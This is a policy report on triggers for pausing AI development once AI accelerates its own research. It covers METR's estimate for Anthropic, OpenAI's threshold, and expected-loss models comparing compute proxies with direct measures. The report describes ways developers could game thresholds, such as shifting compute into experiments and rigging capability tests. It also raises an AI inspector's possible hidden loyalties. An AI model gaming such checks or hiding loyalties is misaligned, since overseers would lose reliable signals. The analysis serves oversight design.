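METR tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the current acceleration. To know the true share, it would have needed to observe Anthropic over the same months without AI assistance. But the company also hired people, bought chips and found better training methods while its models were improving. METR had no decisive evidence on AI's role, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about it. METR also judged that other factors probably played a large part in late 2025, so AI's share may have changed during the period it measured.

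In interviews described by Brinsa, researchers gave different explanations for the speed-up. One said that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to program, and that with AI they tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the largest cause. Both could be right, since more staff and better tools would each increase the number of experiments.

In informal Slack polls, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated these answers as very loose evidence. Even a personal productivity gain of that size could be compatible with only a doubling in the pace of progress. In the earlier example from Anthropic's policy, doubling the pace means effective compute grows 81× a year instead of 9×. If physical compute still grows only 3×, algorithms have to improve 27×, which is three years' normal progress in one.

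Better algorithms in turn need both labour and experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally, as in the earlier formula with σ = 1. If compute for experiments stays the same, making algorithmic progress three times as fast then takes nine times as much labour. Her own range is four to nine times, which she raises to about ten because ideas become harder to find as research speeds up. The result is close to the staff's figure of 12 but doesn't confirm it, because her calculation assumes that AI caused roughly a doubling, which is the point in dispute.

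The amount of code merged is also a poor measure of the acceleration. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argued in July that the eightfold increase in code merged at Anthropic implied that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output. His argument assumes that each line is as useful and concise as before 2025, and some of his colleagues disagreed with his conclusion. Even if he is right, his estimate is of researchers' output, which is again only one input to progress.

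The share credited to AI makes a large difference to how much faster AI has made progress than it would otherwise have been, which is this report's test for the onset of recursive self-improvement. If the overall pace is m times the old one and AI is responsible for a share s of the increase, then the pace without AI would be 1 + (1 − s)(m − 1), and AI has speeded up progress by a factor of

m / (1 + (1 − s)(m − 1)).

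If m is 2 and s is 0.8, the pace without AI would have been 1.2 times the old pace, so AI sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7. The table repeats the calculation for some of METR's other estimates of the pace, and for a share of only 50%.

| Overall pace compared with before | AI's own effect if its share is 80% | AI's own effect if its share is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4× | 1.3× | 1.2× |
| 1.9× | 1.6× | 1.3× |
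| 2.9× | 2.1× | 1.5× |

Most of these figures would count as a marked acceleration to some people, but only one reaches a factor of two. Anthropic's policy avoids part of the difficulty by requiring only that AI plausibly played a substantial role. That standard suits a company deciding when to strengthen its own security, but in a law that could halt a company's research, it would lead to disputes over every alternative explanation.

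One such explanation is that progress became easier. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) suggests that some of the recent speed-up came from reinforcement learning, which produced large gains without a similar increase in research effort. A company could then double its pace of progress for a while with little contribution from AI, and slow down once it had used up the easiest improvements.

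### What compute would have shown

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, so a trigger based on training compute would have detected little of it. Anthropic's training runs might have crossed a fixed threshold during the year, but ordinary growth would have taken them across it at about the same time even if research had not accelerated.

Research compute is a different matter. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that once AI made researchers faster, the company had a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments. He uses a model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which software progress is proportional to

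L^0.55 × K^0.45,

where L is research labour and K is research compute. If both double, progress doubles, and labour accounts for 55% of the increase on a logarithmic scale. Dividing METR's 80% in the same proportion would leave about 44% for AI's labour, and Tadepalli likewise concludes that AI's share is below half once research compute is included.

Whether the extra chips reduce AI's share of the acceleration depends on the comparison. If Anthropic bought or reassigned them because AI had made its researchers more productive, one could credit AI with the chips' effect as well. But a measure of how much faster research became with the same chips has to leave that effect out. A direct trigger would have to specify which comparison it uses, because AI's share, calculated from the same records, could be 80% under one and less than half under the other.

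The answer also affects what the case shows about compute bottlenecks. Davidson thinks it rules out the strongest version of the bottleneck view, because more labour roughly doubled the pace without compute preventing it, though he still thinks compute could limit progress later. If Anthropic greatly increased its research compute over the same period, the case is weaker evidence against a bottleneck, and a measure of research compute would have picked up part of the acceleration. But the company's spending on compute was already growing about fourfold a year, so an outsider who saw only total spending would have struggled to tell whether an increase was a response to AI or ordinary expansion.

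### What the public could check

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers accelerate. METR could publish its main conclusions and state where they depended on redacted evidence, but readers had to trust its judgement more than METR thought ideal.

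The redactions affected the most disputed parts of the case. Cotra writes that the removed material included METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the current acceleration. Mowshowitz says it included METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, and Zinner says it included Anthropic's forecasts for future models. The public can therefore examine the benchmark estimate, which ranges from 1.1× to 2.9×, but not much of the evidence that led METR to settle on about 2× and 80%.

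Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. This concern is reasonable and would arise with any direct trigger, because competitors could use evidence of how AI speeds up research to speed up their own. They would learn much less from the number of chips in a building.

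A government could see the evidence without publishing it. Mowshowitz endorses a suggestion that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would give officials the full report and let them question the people who made the forecasts. Other countries and the public would still have to trust those officials.

METR is fairly independent, but not completely. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR runs on donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, although companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free. Anthropic also invited the investigation, and might have been less forthcoming if a result of two had obliged it to stop work, especially just before a stock-market listing.

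The company did slow some of its work soon afterwards. By 30 November, it had postponed pre-training of its next model, adopted the 14-day waiting period and, as Constantin reports, paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better safeguards against misuse. It said that no safety or security incident had caused the postponement. Management chose these measures, and the policy did not set their length in advance.

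### OpenAI's fivefold threshold

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework comes closer to requiring a pause. If AI self-improvement reaches the "Critical" level, the company is to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. One sign of that level would be an AI agent that does research better than the best human scientists. The other would be a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, or about four weeks, with that pace sustained for several months.

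*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that this threshold would be met much too late. If "several months" means six, a company progressing at five times the old pace would make two and a half years' worth of progress before meeting it. The essay puts the total at roughly three years, even on the generous assumption that the pace stays at five times after reaching that level. At four weeks per generation, the company would have produced about six generations of models in those six months. On METR's estimate for Anthropic, a company could be progressing twice as fast as before and still be far from this threshold.

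The second criticism is that OpenAI assesses itself. According to the GPT-5.5 documentation, outside organisations tested the model for biological and cyber risks, but self-improvement was the only tracked category with no external evaluators. The framework also lets OpenAI reduce its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparable system without similar protections. OpenAI would have to acknowledge the change publicly, remain more protective than the competitor and judge that the change did not meaningfully increase overall risk.

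Finally, the essay argues that nobody could measure the threshold as written, because OpenAI has not defined a "generational" improvement or said how to compare two releases. METR's work partly answers this objection, because a capabilities index can give a rate of improvement without a definition of "generation". But the estimates for Anthropic still differed by a factor of more than two and a half. With a margin of error that large, researchers could measure a true fourfold acceleration as fivefold.

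The essay would replace the threshold with a measure of what models can do. Development would stop once a model succeeded half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two months, or about 330 working hours. An independent body would run the tests. In November, METR reported a figure of 27 hours for the best public models. If that doubles every 3.6 months, they would reach the limit in about 13 months. Outsiders could run such a test without a company's staffing records or research logs if they had access to its unreleased models. However, the test would measure the ability to do long tasks, and a company's research might accelerate well before its models reached the limit.

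## When a verifiable proxy is better than an unverifiable direct trigger

Because Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence, everyone else had to rely on METR's judgement. A rival company might refuse to halt its own work on that basis, and a rival government almost certainly would. The case for using compute as the trigger instead has three premises and a conclusion:

- A pause binds rivals only if each of them can see that the trigger has gone off.
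- Outsiders can see compute.
- Outsiders cannot see an acceleration of research.
- Compute should therefore be the trigger.

Each premise is partly true. The conclusion also depends on an unstated assumption, that compute tracks the acceleration closely enough to be useful.

### What a pause needs others to see

Contract economists distinguish between what the parties to an agreement observe and what a third party can verify. *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation* (Hart and Moore, 1985) considers a buyer and a seller who agree to trade one item at a later date. Before they trade, both learn how much the item is worth to the buyer and how much it costs the seller to supply. A court can establish only whether they traded, how much the buyer paid and what messages they exchanged. The court therefore cannot enforce a clause that makes the price depend on the item's value, even though both parties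 know that value.

*Renegotiation-Proof Implementation and Time Preferences* (Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1992) uses an example from the economist Jean Tirole that shows how a contract can fail when it depends on something a court cannot verify. A seller has to spend 1.2 to make an item before anyone knows whether it will be worth 1 or 2 to the buyer, and the two values are equally likely. The item is worth making because its average value is 1.5, but no fixed price works. At any price up to 1, the seller loses money. At any higher price, the buyer refuses the item when it is worth only 1, so the seller sells it half the time for at most 2 and receives at most 1 on average. Charging 0.9 in the bad case and 1.7 in the good case would bring the seller 1.3 on average and never charge the buyer more than the item is worth. But if a court cannot tell the cases apart, the buyer can always claim the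 bad one and pay only 0.9.

A rule that developers must stop once AI has doubled the pace of their research has the same weakness. In Hart and Moore's model, the buyer and seller both know the facts but cannot prove them. A developer's rivals usually don't even know how fast its research is going.

Who has to see the trigger depends on who enforces the pause. Under a national law, the regulator and the courts need the evidence, and companies need only trust that the regulator treats them all alike. IFP thinks domestic enforcement may be feasible today without new technology, because governments can threaten legal action. A reliable international agreement would currently require intrusive measures such as large-scale inspections or shutting down data centres. The premise that rivals need to see the trigger themselves is therefore much stronger between countries than within one.

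It also confuses whether the trigger has gone off with whether everyone has stopped. Rivals want to know both, and inspectors would have to monitor chips to check the second whatever the trigger was. A government that could reliably check that its rivals had stopped might accept a trigger based partly on judgement, since a false alarm would at least hold them back too.

Messages can partly make up for what a court cannot observe. In Hart and Moore's model, the buyer and seller can send each other signed letters and later show them to the court. The best contract depends heavily on whether a public record of the letters exists. Without one, either party can deny having received a letter, which leaves few ways to adjust the price. A pause law could similarly require every developer to file a signed statement each month on whether AI had doubled the pace of its research. The statement alone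 would prove nothing, but a false one could lead to prosecution, and everyone would notice a missing one. However, a company in the lead would be reluctant to report an acceleration, while one that had fallen behind might report one falsely if that would stop the leaders.

Hart and Moore also assume that the buyer and seller can cancel their contract whenever both want to. If a pause were only an agreement among the leading companies, they could cancel it the day the trigger went off, even if everyone could see that it had.

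### What outsiders can see

Outsiders can most easily see chips and buildings, but a compute trigger needs a figure for the compute used in a training run or in research. Ansari assessed 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict compute through hardware and found that those most needed for a treaty are the least mature. Software that identifies AI training from cloud records becomes less accurate when a developer spreads a run across several cloud companies. IFP reports that, even by optimistic counts, barely 50 people worldwide work on the technical side of verification. So in late 2026, outsiders can check the compute of cooperative developers in their own country and can probably find large sites elsewhere, but they would struggle to measure a particular training run in a rival state.

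Research speed is partly visible because anyone can test released models and plot the results, though different tests may show different trends. IFP noted in August that Anthropic's own benchmarking suggested its Mythos models had started a steeper trend, while Epoch AI's independent benchmarking showed no recent speed-up.

Some of the measures of automation that Chan and colleagues propose are also fairly easy to check, because staff numbers and research spending appear in payrolls and accounts. They stress that no single measure tracks automation perfectly, and suggest that companies could report sensitive figures to governments in confidence, perhaps for publication as industry-wide totals. Totals would protect trade secrets but could hide an important acceleration at one company. If one of five similar companies doubled its pace while the others stayed the same, the average pace would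 rise by only 20%.

Whether compute is a better trigger than research speed depends on how much accuracy a regulator gives up by using the measure that is easier to verify. This would be true even if compute were perfectly visible and research speed perfectly hidden, because a measure can be easy to verify and still be unrelated to AI research.

### Weighing accuracy against silence

To illustrate that trade-off with invented numbers, suppose there is a 0.2 probability that recursive self-improvement begins during the period in question. Suppose also that missing the onset causes 10 units of harm and pausing without an onset causes 1.

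A compute proxy detects 60% of onsets and gives a false alarm in 30% of cases without one. Its expected loss is

0.2 × 0.4 × 10 + 0.8 × 0.3 × 1 = 0.80 + 0.24 = 1.04.

A direct measure detects 90% of onsets and gives a false alarm in only 5% of cases without one. But the evidence is inside the company, and an alarm reaches the regulator only with probability q. The expected loss is

0.2 × (1 − 0.9q) × 10 + 0.8 × 0.05q × 1 = 2 − 1.76q.

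The direct trigger's loss is 0.24 if every alarm reaches the regulator, less than a quarter of the proxy's, and 2 if none does, the same as with no trigger. The two triggers are equally good when 2 − 1.76q = 1.04, or q is about 0.55. Below that, the proxy is better, even though the direct measure is far more accurate.

Dishonesty is only one reason q may be low. An auditor may lack the right records, company lawyers may delay a report, or officials may not believe it. An alarm is also of little use if it comes after most of the acceleration is over.

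With these numbers, however, pausing immediately would be better than waiting for the proxy. An immediate pause has an expected loss of 0.8, because it is unnecessary with probability 0.8 and an unnecessary pause has a loss of 1 unit. If the proxy gives no alarm, the probability that an onset has occurred is still 12.5%, which is high enough to justify a pause when the loss from a miss is ten times the loss from a false alarm. Waiting is better only if the loss from an unnecessary pause is more than about 1.4 units.

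The proxy's hit rate would probably also fall, because reaching a given capability takes less compute each year. If the hit rate is h and false alarms stay at 30%, the proxy's expected loss is 2.24 − 2h. In the table, h is assumed to fall by 15 percentage points a year.

| Years after the threshold takes effect | Onsets the proxy detects | Proxy's expected loss | Proxy is better if q is below |
|---|---|---|---|
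| 0 | 60% | 1.04 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 45% | 1.34 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 30% | 1.64 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 15% | 1.94 | 0.03 |

After three years, the direct measure would be better even if the regulator heard about only one alarm in twenty. The regulator could lower the threshold to keep the hit rate at 60%, but would then get more false alarms. If the false-alarm rate doubled to 60%, the proxy's loss would be 1.28, and the direct measure would be better at any q above about 0.41. A government might therefore start with a compute trigger and replace it once auditors had enough access to raise q.

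### When compute becomes a target

Developers' incentives are another reason, besides better algorithms, to expect the hit rate to fall. Researchers have measured how closely compute tracks capability when developers had little reason to stay below any particular figure. If crossing a threshold meant a halt, developers would have a very strong reason to stay below it. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which Hooker (2024) quotes in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Hooker also describes how Soviet five-year plans, which set targets mainly for quantity, led factories to produce more and more goods, many so poor that people threw them away immediately.

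Some companies might count compute in whatever way gives the lowest total. Hooker pointed out in 2024 that lawmakers had not specified how to treat training done in separate stages, or models that use only some of their parameters for each piece of text. The European Commission has since answered many such questions for its own law, though its exemptions leave companies some room to choose the method that gives the lowest total.

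A more worrying response would be to change the research. Suppose a pause begins when any developer passes 10^27 FLOP in a single training run. A company that was planning a run of 2 × 10^27 FLOP instead trains a model with 9 × 10^26 and uses the remaining 1.1 × 10^27 for experiments and for running AI systems that do research. Its largest run now looks less worrying, but the company has more capacity for self-improvement than it would have had without the rule.

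Heim and Koessler are less worried about evasion. They argue that using less compute with the same methods produces a worse model, and they regard efficiency gains as natural progress, not as a way of dodging the rule. Their argument is convincing for a reporting requirement, since few companies would accept a worse model to avoid paperwork, but less convincing for a halt, because a company might accept a somewhat worse model if the alternative was to stop work.

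Direct measures can be manipulated too, often more easily. Companies can rig capability tests, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Institute for Law & AI) adds that proving a model lacks an ability is much harder than proving it has one. Surveys are even easier to manipulate. If employees knew that answering "twice as fast" would halt their own work, some would give a lower figure. A company that stays below a compute threshold at least gives up some capability, but it loses nothing when its employees give misleading survey answers.

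False alarms also weaken a trigger because an unnecessary halt would give companies and politicians good reason to resist the next one. In the example, only a third of the proxy's alarms are correct, compared with 82% of the direct measure's. If the false-alarm rates apply independently to each year and three years pass without an onset, the chance of at least one false alarm is 66% for the proxy and 14% for the direct measure. If resistance after an unnecessary halt halved the chance that developers obeyed the proxy's next alarm, the proxy's expected loss would rise from 1.04 to 1.52, halfway to the loss with no trigger.

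Another disadvantage of a fixed threshold is that it can give only one alarm. Once developers have crossed it, the regulator has to choose a higher figure just after the last one turned out to be wrong. Hooker expects repeated revisions to damage credibility even when a threshold only determines which models need more scrutiny.

### From filter to halt

Hooker concludes that compute thresholds, as governments have implemented them, are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk", partly because small models increasingly outperform much larger ones. For example, Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily beats the older BLOOM, which has 176 billion. Fixed limits work well for quantities with stable patterns, such as birth weight, but the relationship between compute and performance changes quickly. Hooker also finds no published justification for choosing 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP over any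 other figure.

Hooker would replace the fixed threshold with one that adjusts automatically. Each year, regulators would rank models on an index of several measures and examine the top 5 to 10%. The EU's poverty threshold, set at 60% of median income, adjusts in a similar way. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy primer that draws on Hooker's essay, also suggests dynamic thresholds, along with clearer rules for counting FLOP. Like a threshold tied to the largest training run, a percentile could select models for inspection but not trigger a pause, because some models will always be in the top 10%. The index would be easier to adapt to detecting recursive self-improvement, provided that regulators chose measures relevant to AI research.

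Hooker also finds that researchers are generally poor at predicting which abilities will appear as models grow, but that performance at writing code has improved fairly predictably over ten orders of magnitude of compute. Much of AI research is programming, so compute may predict a model's ability to do that part of the work better than it predicts many other abilities. It probably predicts less well whether a model can choose good research questions.

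Heim and Koessler cite Hooker's essay to support their view that compute is a crude proxy, but object that it lacks nuance about the purpose of thresholds and describes existing laws inaccurately. The EU's threshold, for instance, creates only a presumption, which the developer can challenge. The Institute for Law & AI similarly describes a threshold as a filter that should lead to further scrutiny. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defends this use, arguing that the most advanced language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute.

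Hooker mainly criticizes compute as a measure of risk, while Heim and Koessler defend it as a way to choose which models to examine, so they agree on more than their conclusions suggest. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* distinguishes these uses by cost. It considers thresholds acceptable for getting large developers to talk to the government about their safety plans, but probably ineffective for any rule that imposes real costs on them. A halt is such a rule, and would cost developers the most.

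Early estimates and outside checks of compute are as useful for a halt as for a filter. What does not carry over is the tolerance for false alarms, because a halt takes effect before a closer test can clear the harmless models. In the example, the proxy becomes less attractive as an unnecessary pause becomes more expensive:

| Cost of an unnecessary pause | Loss with no trigger | Loss from pausing immediately | Loss with the compute proxy | Proxy is better than the direct measure if q is below |
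|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 1.04 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.28 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 1.52 | 0.29 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 0 |

If the penalty for a false alarm is 5, the proxy is no better than having no trigger. The direct measure still helps, even if its alarms rarely reach the regulator, because few of them are false.

Heim and Koessler advise that stricter requirements should have higher thresholds. Suppose a regulator raises the threshold until the proxy detects only 30% of onsets but gives false alarms in 5% of cases where no onset has occurred. This reduces the expected loss from 2.0 to 1.6 if an unnecessary pause causes a loss of 5, but increases it from 1.04 to 1.44 if the pause causes a loss of 1. A threshold for halting should therefore be well above one for testing, even though it would then miss most onsets.

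The Institute for Law & AI lists a pause among the proposals for which a compute threshold could determine when obligations begin. It also describes tiered schemes that would ban training above a certain level of compute, except perhaps by an international safety consortium or a developer with strong evidence that its run is safe. The exception for safe runs would bring back a second test alongside the compute threshold, but the developer would have to pass it before training instead of after.

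### Combining the two

*Policy on the AI Exponential*, a proposal Amodei published in June 2026, uses compute only to select models for testing. A qualified third party would have to test every model above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block a model's release if the tests showed unacceptable risks. The testers could work for a government agency, like the US Federal Aviation Administration, or for private organisations that the government authorises and inspects.

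This plan uses compute where it is most useful, but the plan is not yet a pause trigger. Blocking a model's release would not stop its developer from using it internally for research. The developer might also test the model only shortly before release, after months of internal use. For the plan to trigger a pause, the developer would have to test the model before using it internally, and a failed test would have to restrict the developer's research.

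Regulators could also combine the two signals by pausing when either one gives an alarm, or only when both do. The next table compares these rules using the earlier numbers, with q at 0.5 and assuming the two signals' errors are independent. In its last row, the regulator sets the compute threshold low enough to select 95% of true onsets, along with 80% of harmless cases, and the law ensures that every test result reaches the regulator.

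| Rule for pausing | Onsets detected | False alarms | Loss if an unnecessary pause costs 1 | Loss if it costs 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute alone | 60% | 30% | 1.04 | 2.00 |
| Direct measure alone | 45% | 2.5% | 1.12 | 1.20 |
| Either signal | 78% | 32% | 0.69 | 1.71 |
| Both signals | 27% | 0.8% | 1.47 | 1.49 |
| Low compute threshold, then compulsory test | 86% | 4% | 0.32 | 0.45 |

Pausing when either signal fires reduces missed onsets, because each can detect some that the other misses. But every false alarm from the proxy also causes a pause, so whether the rule is a good one depends on how much harm an unnecessary pause does. The rule also helps less if both signals tend to miss the same onsets, which could easily happen if a company accelerated by secretly improving its algorithms on chips it already had.

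Requiring both signals almost eliminates false alarms but misses nearly three-quarters of onsets. It also lets the company block a pause by saying nothing, however much compute it is using. This rule would suit a government that feared an unnecessary halt far more than a missed onset, or one whose auditors the company could not easily hide information from.

Using compute to select companies for a compulsory test does best in the table, but most of the improvement comes from making the test compulsory. If companies could still suppress half of the results, the loss would be about 1.16, with an unnecessary pause counted as a loss of 1. That is higher than the loss from using compute alone. The compute threshold should be low, because a harmless model above it only has to take a test.

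A fourth possibility is to reverse the burden of proof. Passing the compute threshold would start a short hold, which the developer could end by opening its records and showing that AI had not accelerated its research. The developer would have a reason to disclose, because withholding its records would prolong the hold instead of preventing it. Suppose a short hold carries a loss of 0.2, a full pause without an onset carries a loss of 5, and examining the records is as accurate as the direct measure. The expected loss is then about 1.0, compared with 2.0 if the compute threshold led straight to a full pause. The hold would still miss every onset that happened below the threshold.

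### Evaluators inside the company

The case for a direct trigger depends on raising q, and the most promising way to raise it is to place outsiders inside the company. IFP recommends that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that evaluates AI, place staff in the leading companies to follow their major research projects and internal use of models. The staff could see things that rarely appear in written reports, such as which experiments researchers have stopped supervising. They could also notice an acceleration months before it appears in a new model's benchmark results.

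An evaluator's presence lets one more person observe the acceleration. To make it verifiable, the evaluator also needs access to the relevant records, freedom to report without the company's permission, and a regulator that will act on the report without seeing every detail behind it. If these three conditions are independent and each has a probability of 0.8, q is 0.8³, or about 0.51. That is slightly below the 0.55 the direct measure needs to beat the proxy when the loss from an unnecessary pause is 1, but it is enough when the loss is 2 or more. If each probability is 0.9, q is about 0.73, and the direct measure is better in both cases.

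The greatest weakness of voluntary arrangements is that they limit what evaluators can report, as METR's redacted evidence at Anthropic shows. A law could require evaluators to send the regulator a signed finding every month, whether or not they saw an acceleration, and treat a missing finding as an alarm. The company could keep its trade secrets out of the published version, but could not withhold the finding. Regular reports would also help protect evaluators from pressure, since a company would find it harder to suppress a routine monthly statement than a single report that threatened to stop its work.

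Whether a finding counts as verified also depends on who has to accept it. A US court might accept the word of a US official who had worked inside a company for a year, but the Chinese government would have little reason to. A treaty would need inspectors whom both sides trusted, or evidence that neither side could easily fake. IFP describes a possible substitute, a mutually trusted AI inspector that would examine the sensitive records, report only whether a company had broken the agreement, and then have its memory wiped. IFP does not consider this or any other AI verification technology mature. The two governments would also have to agree that the AI had no hidden loyalties, which may be as hard as agreeing on a human inspector.

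So q could stay very low between rival states for some time. At a q of 0.1, the direct measure's expected loss in the original example is 1.82, and the compute proxy remains better until its hit rate falls to about 21%. If the hit rate falls by 15 percentage points a year, it will reach that level in a little over two and a half years.
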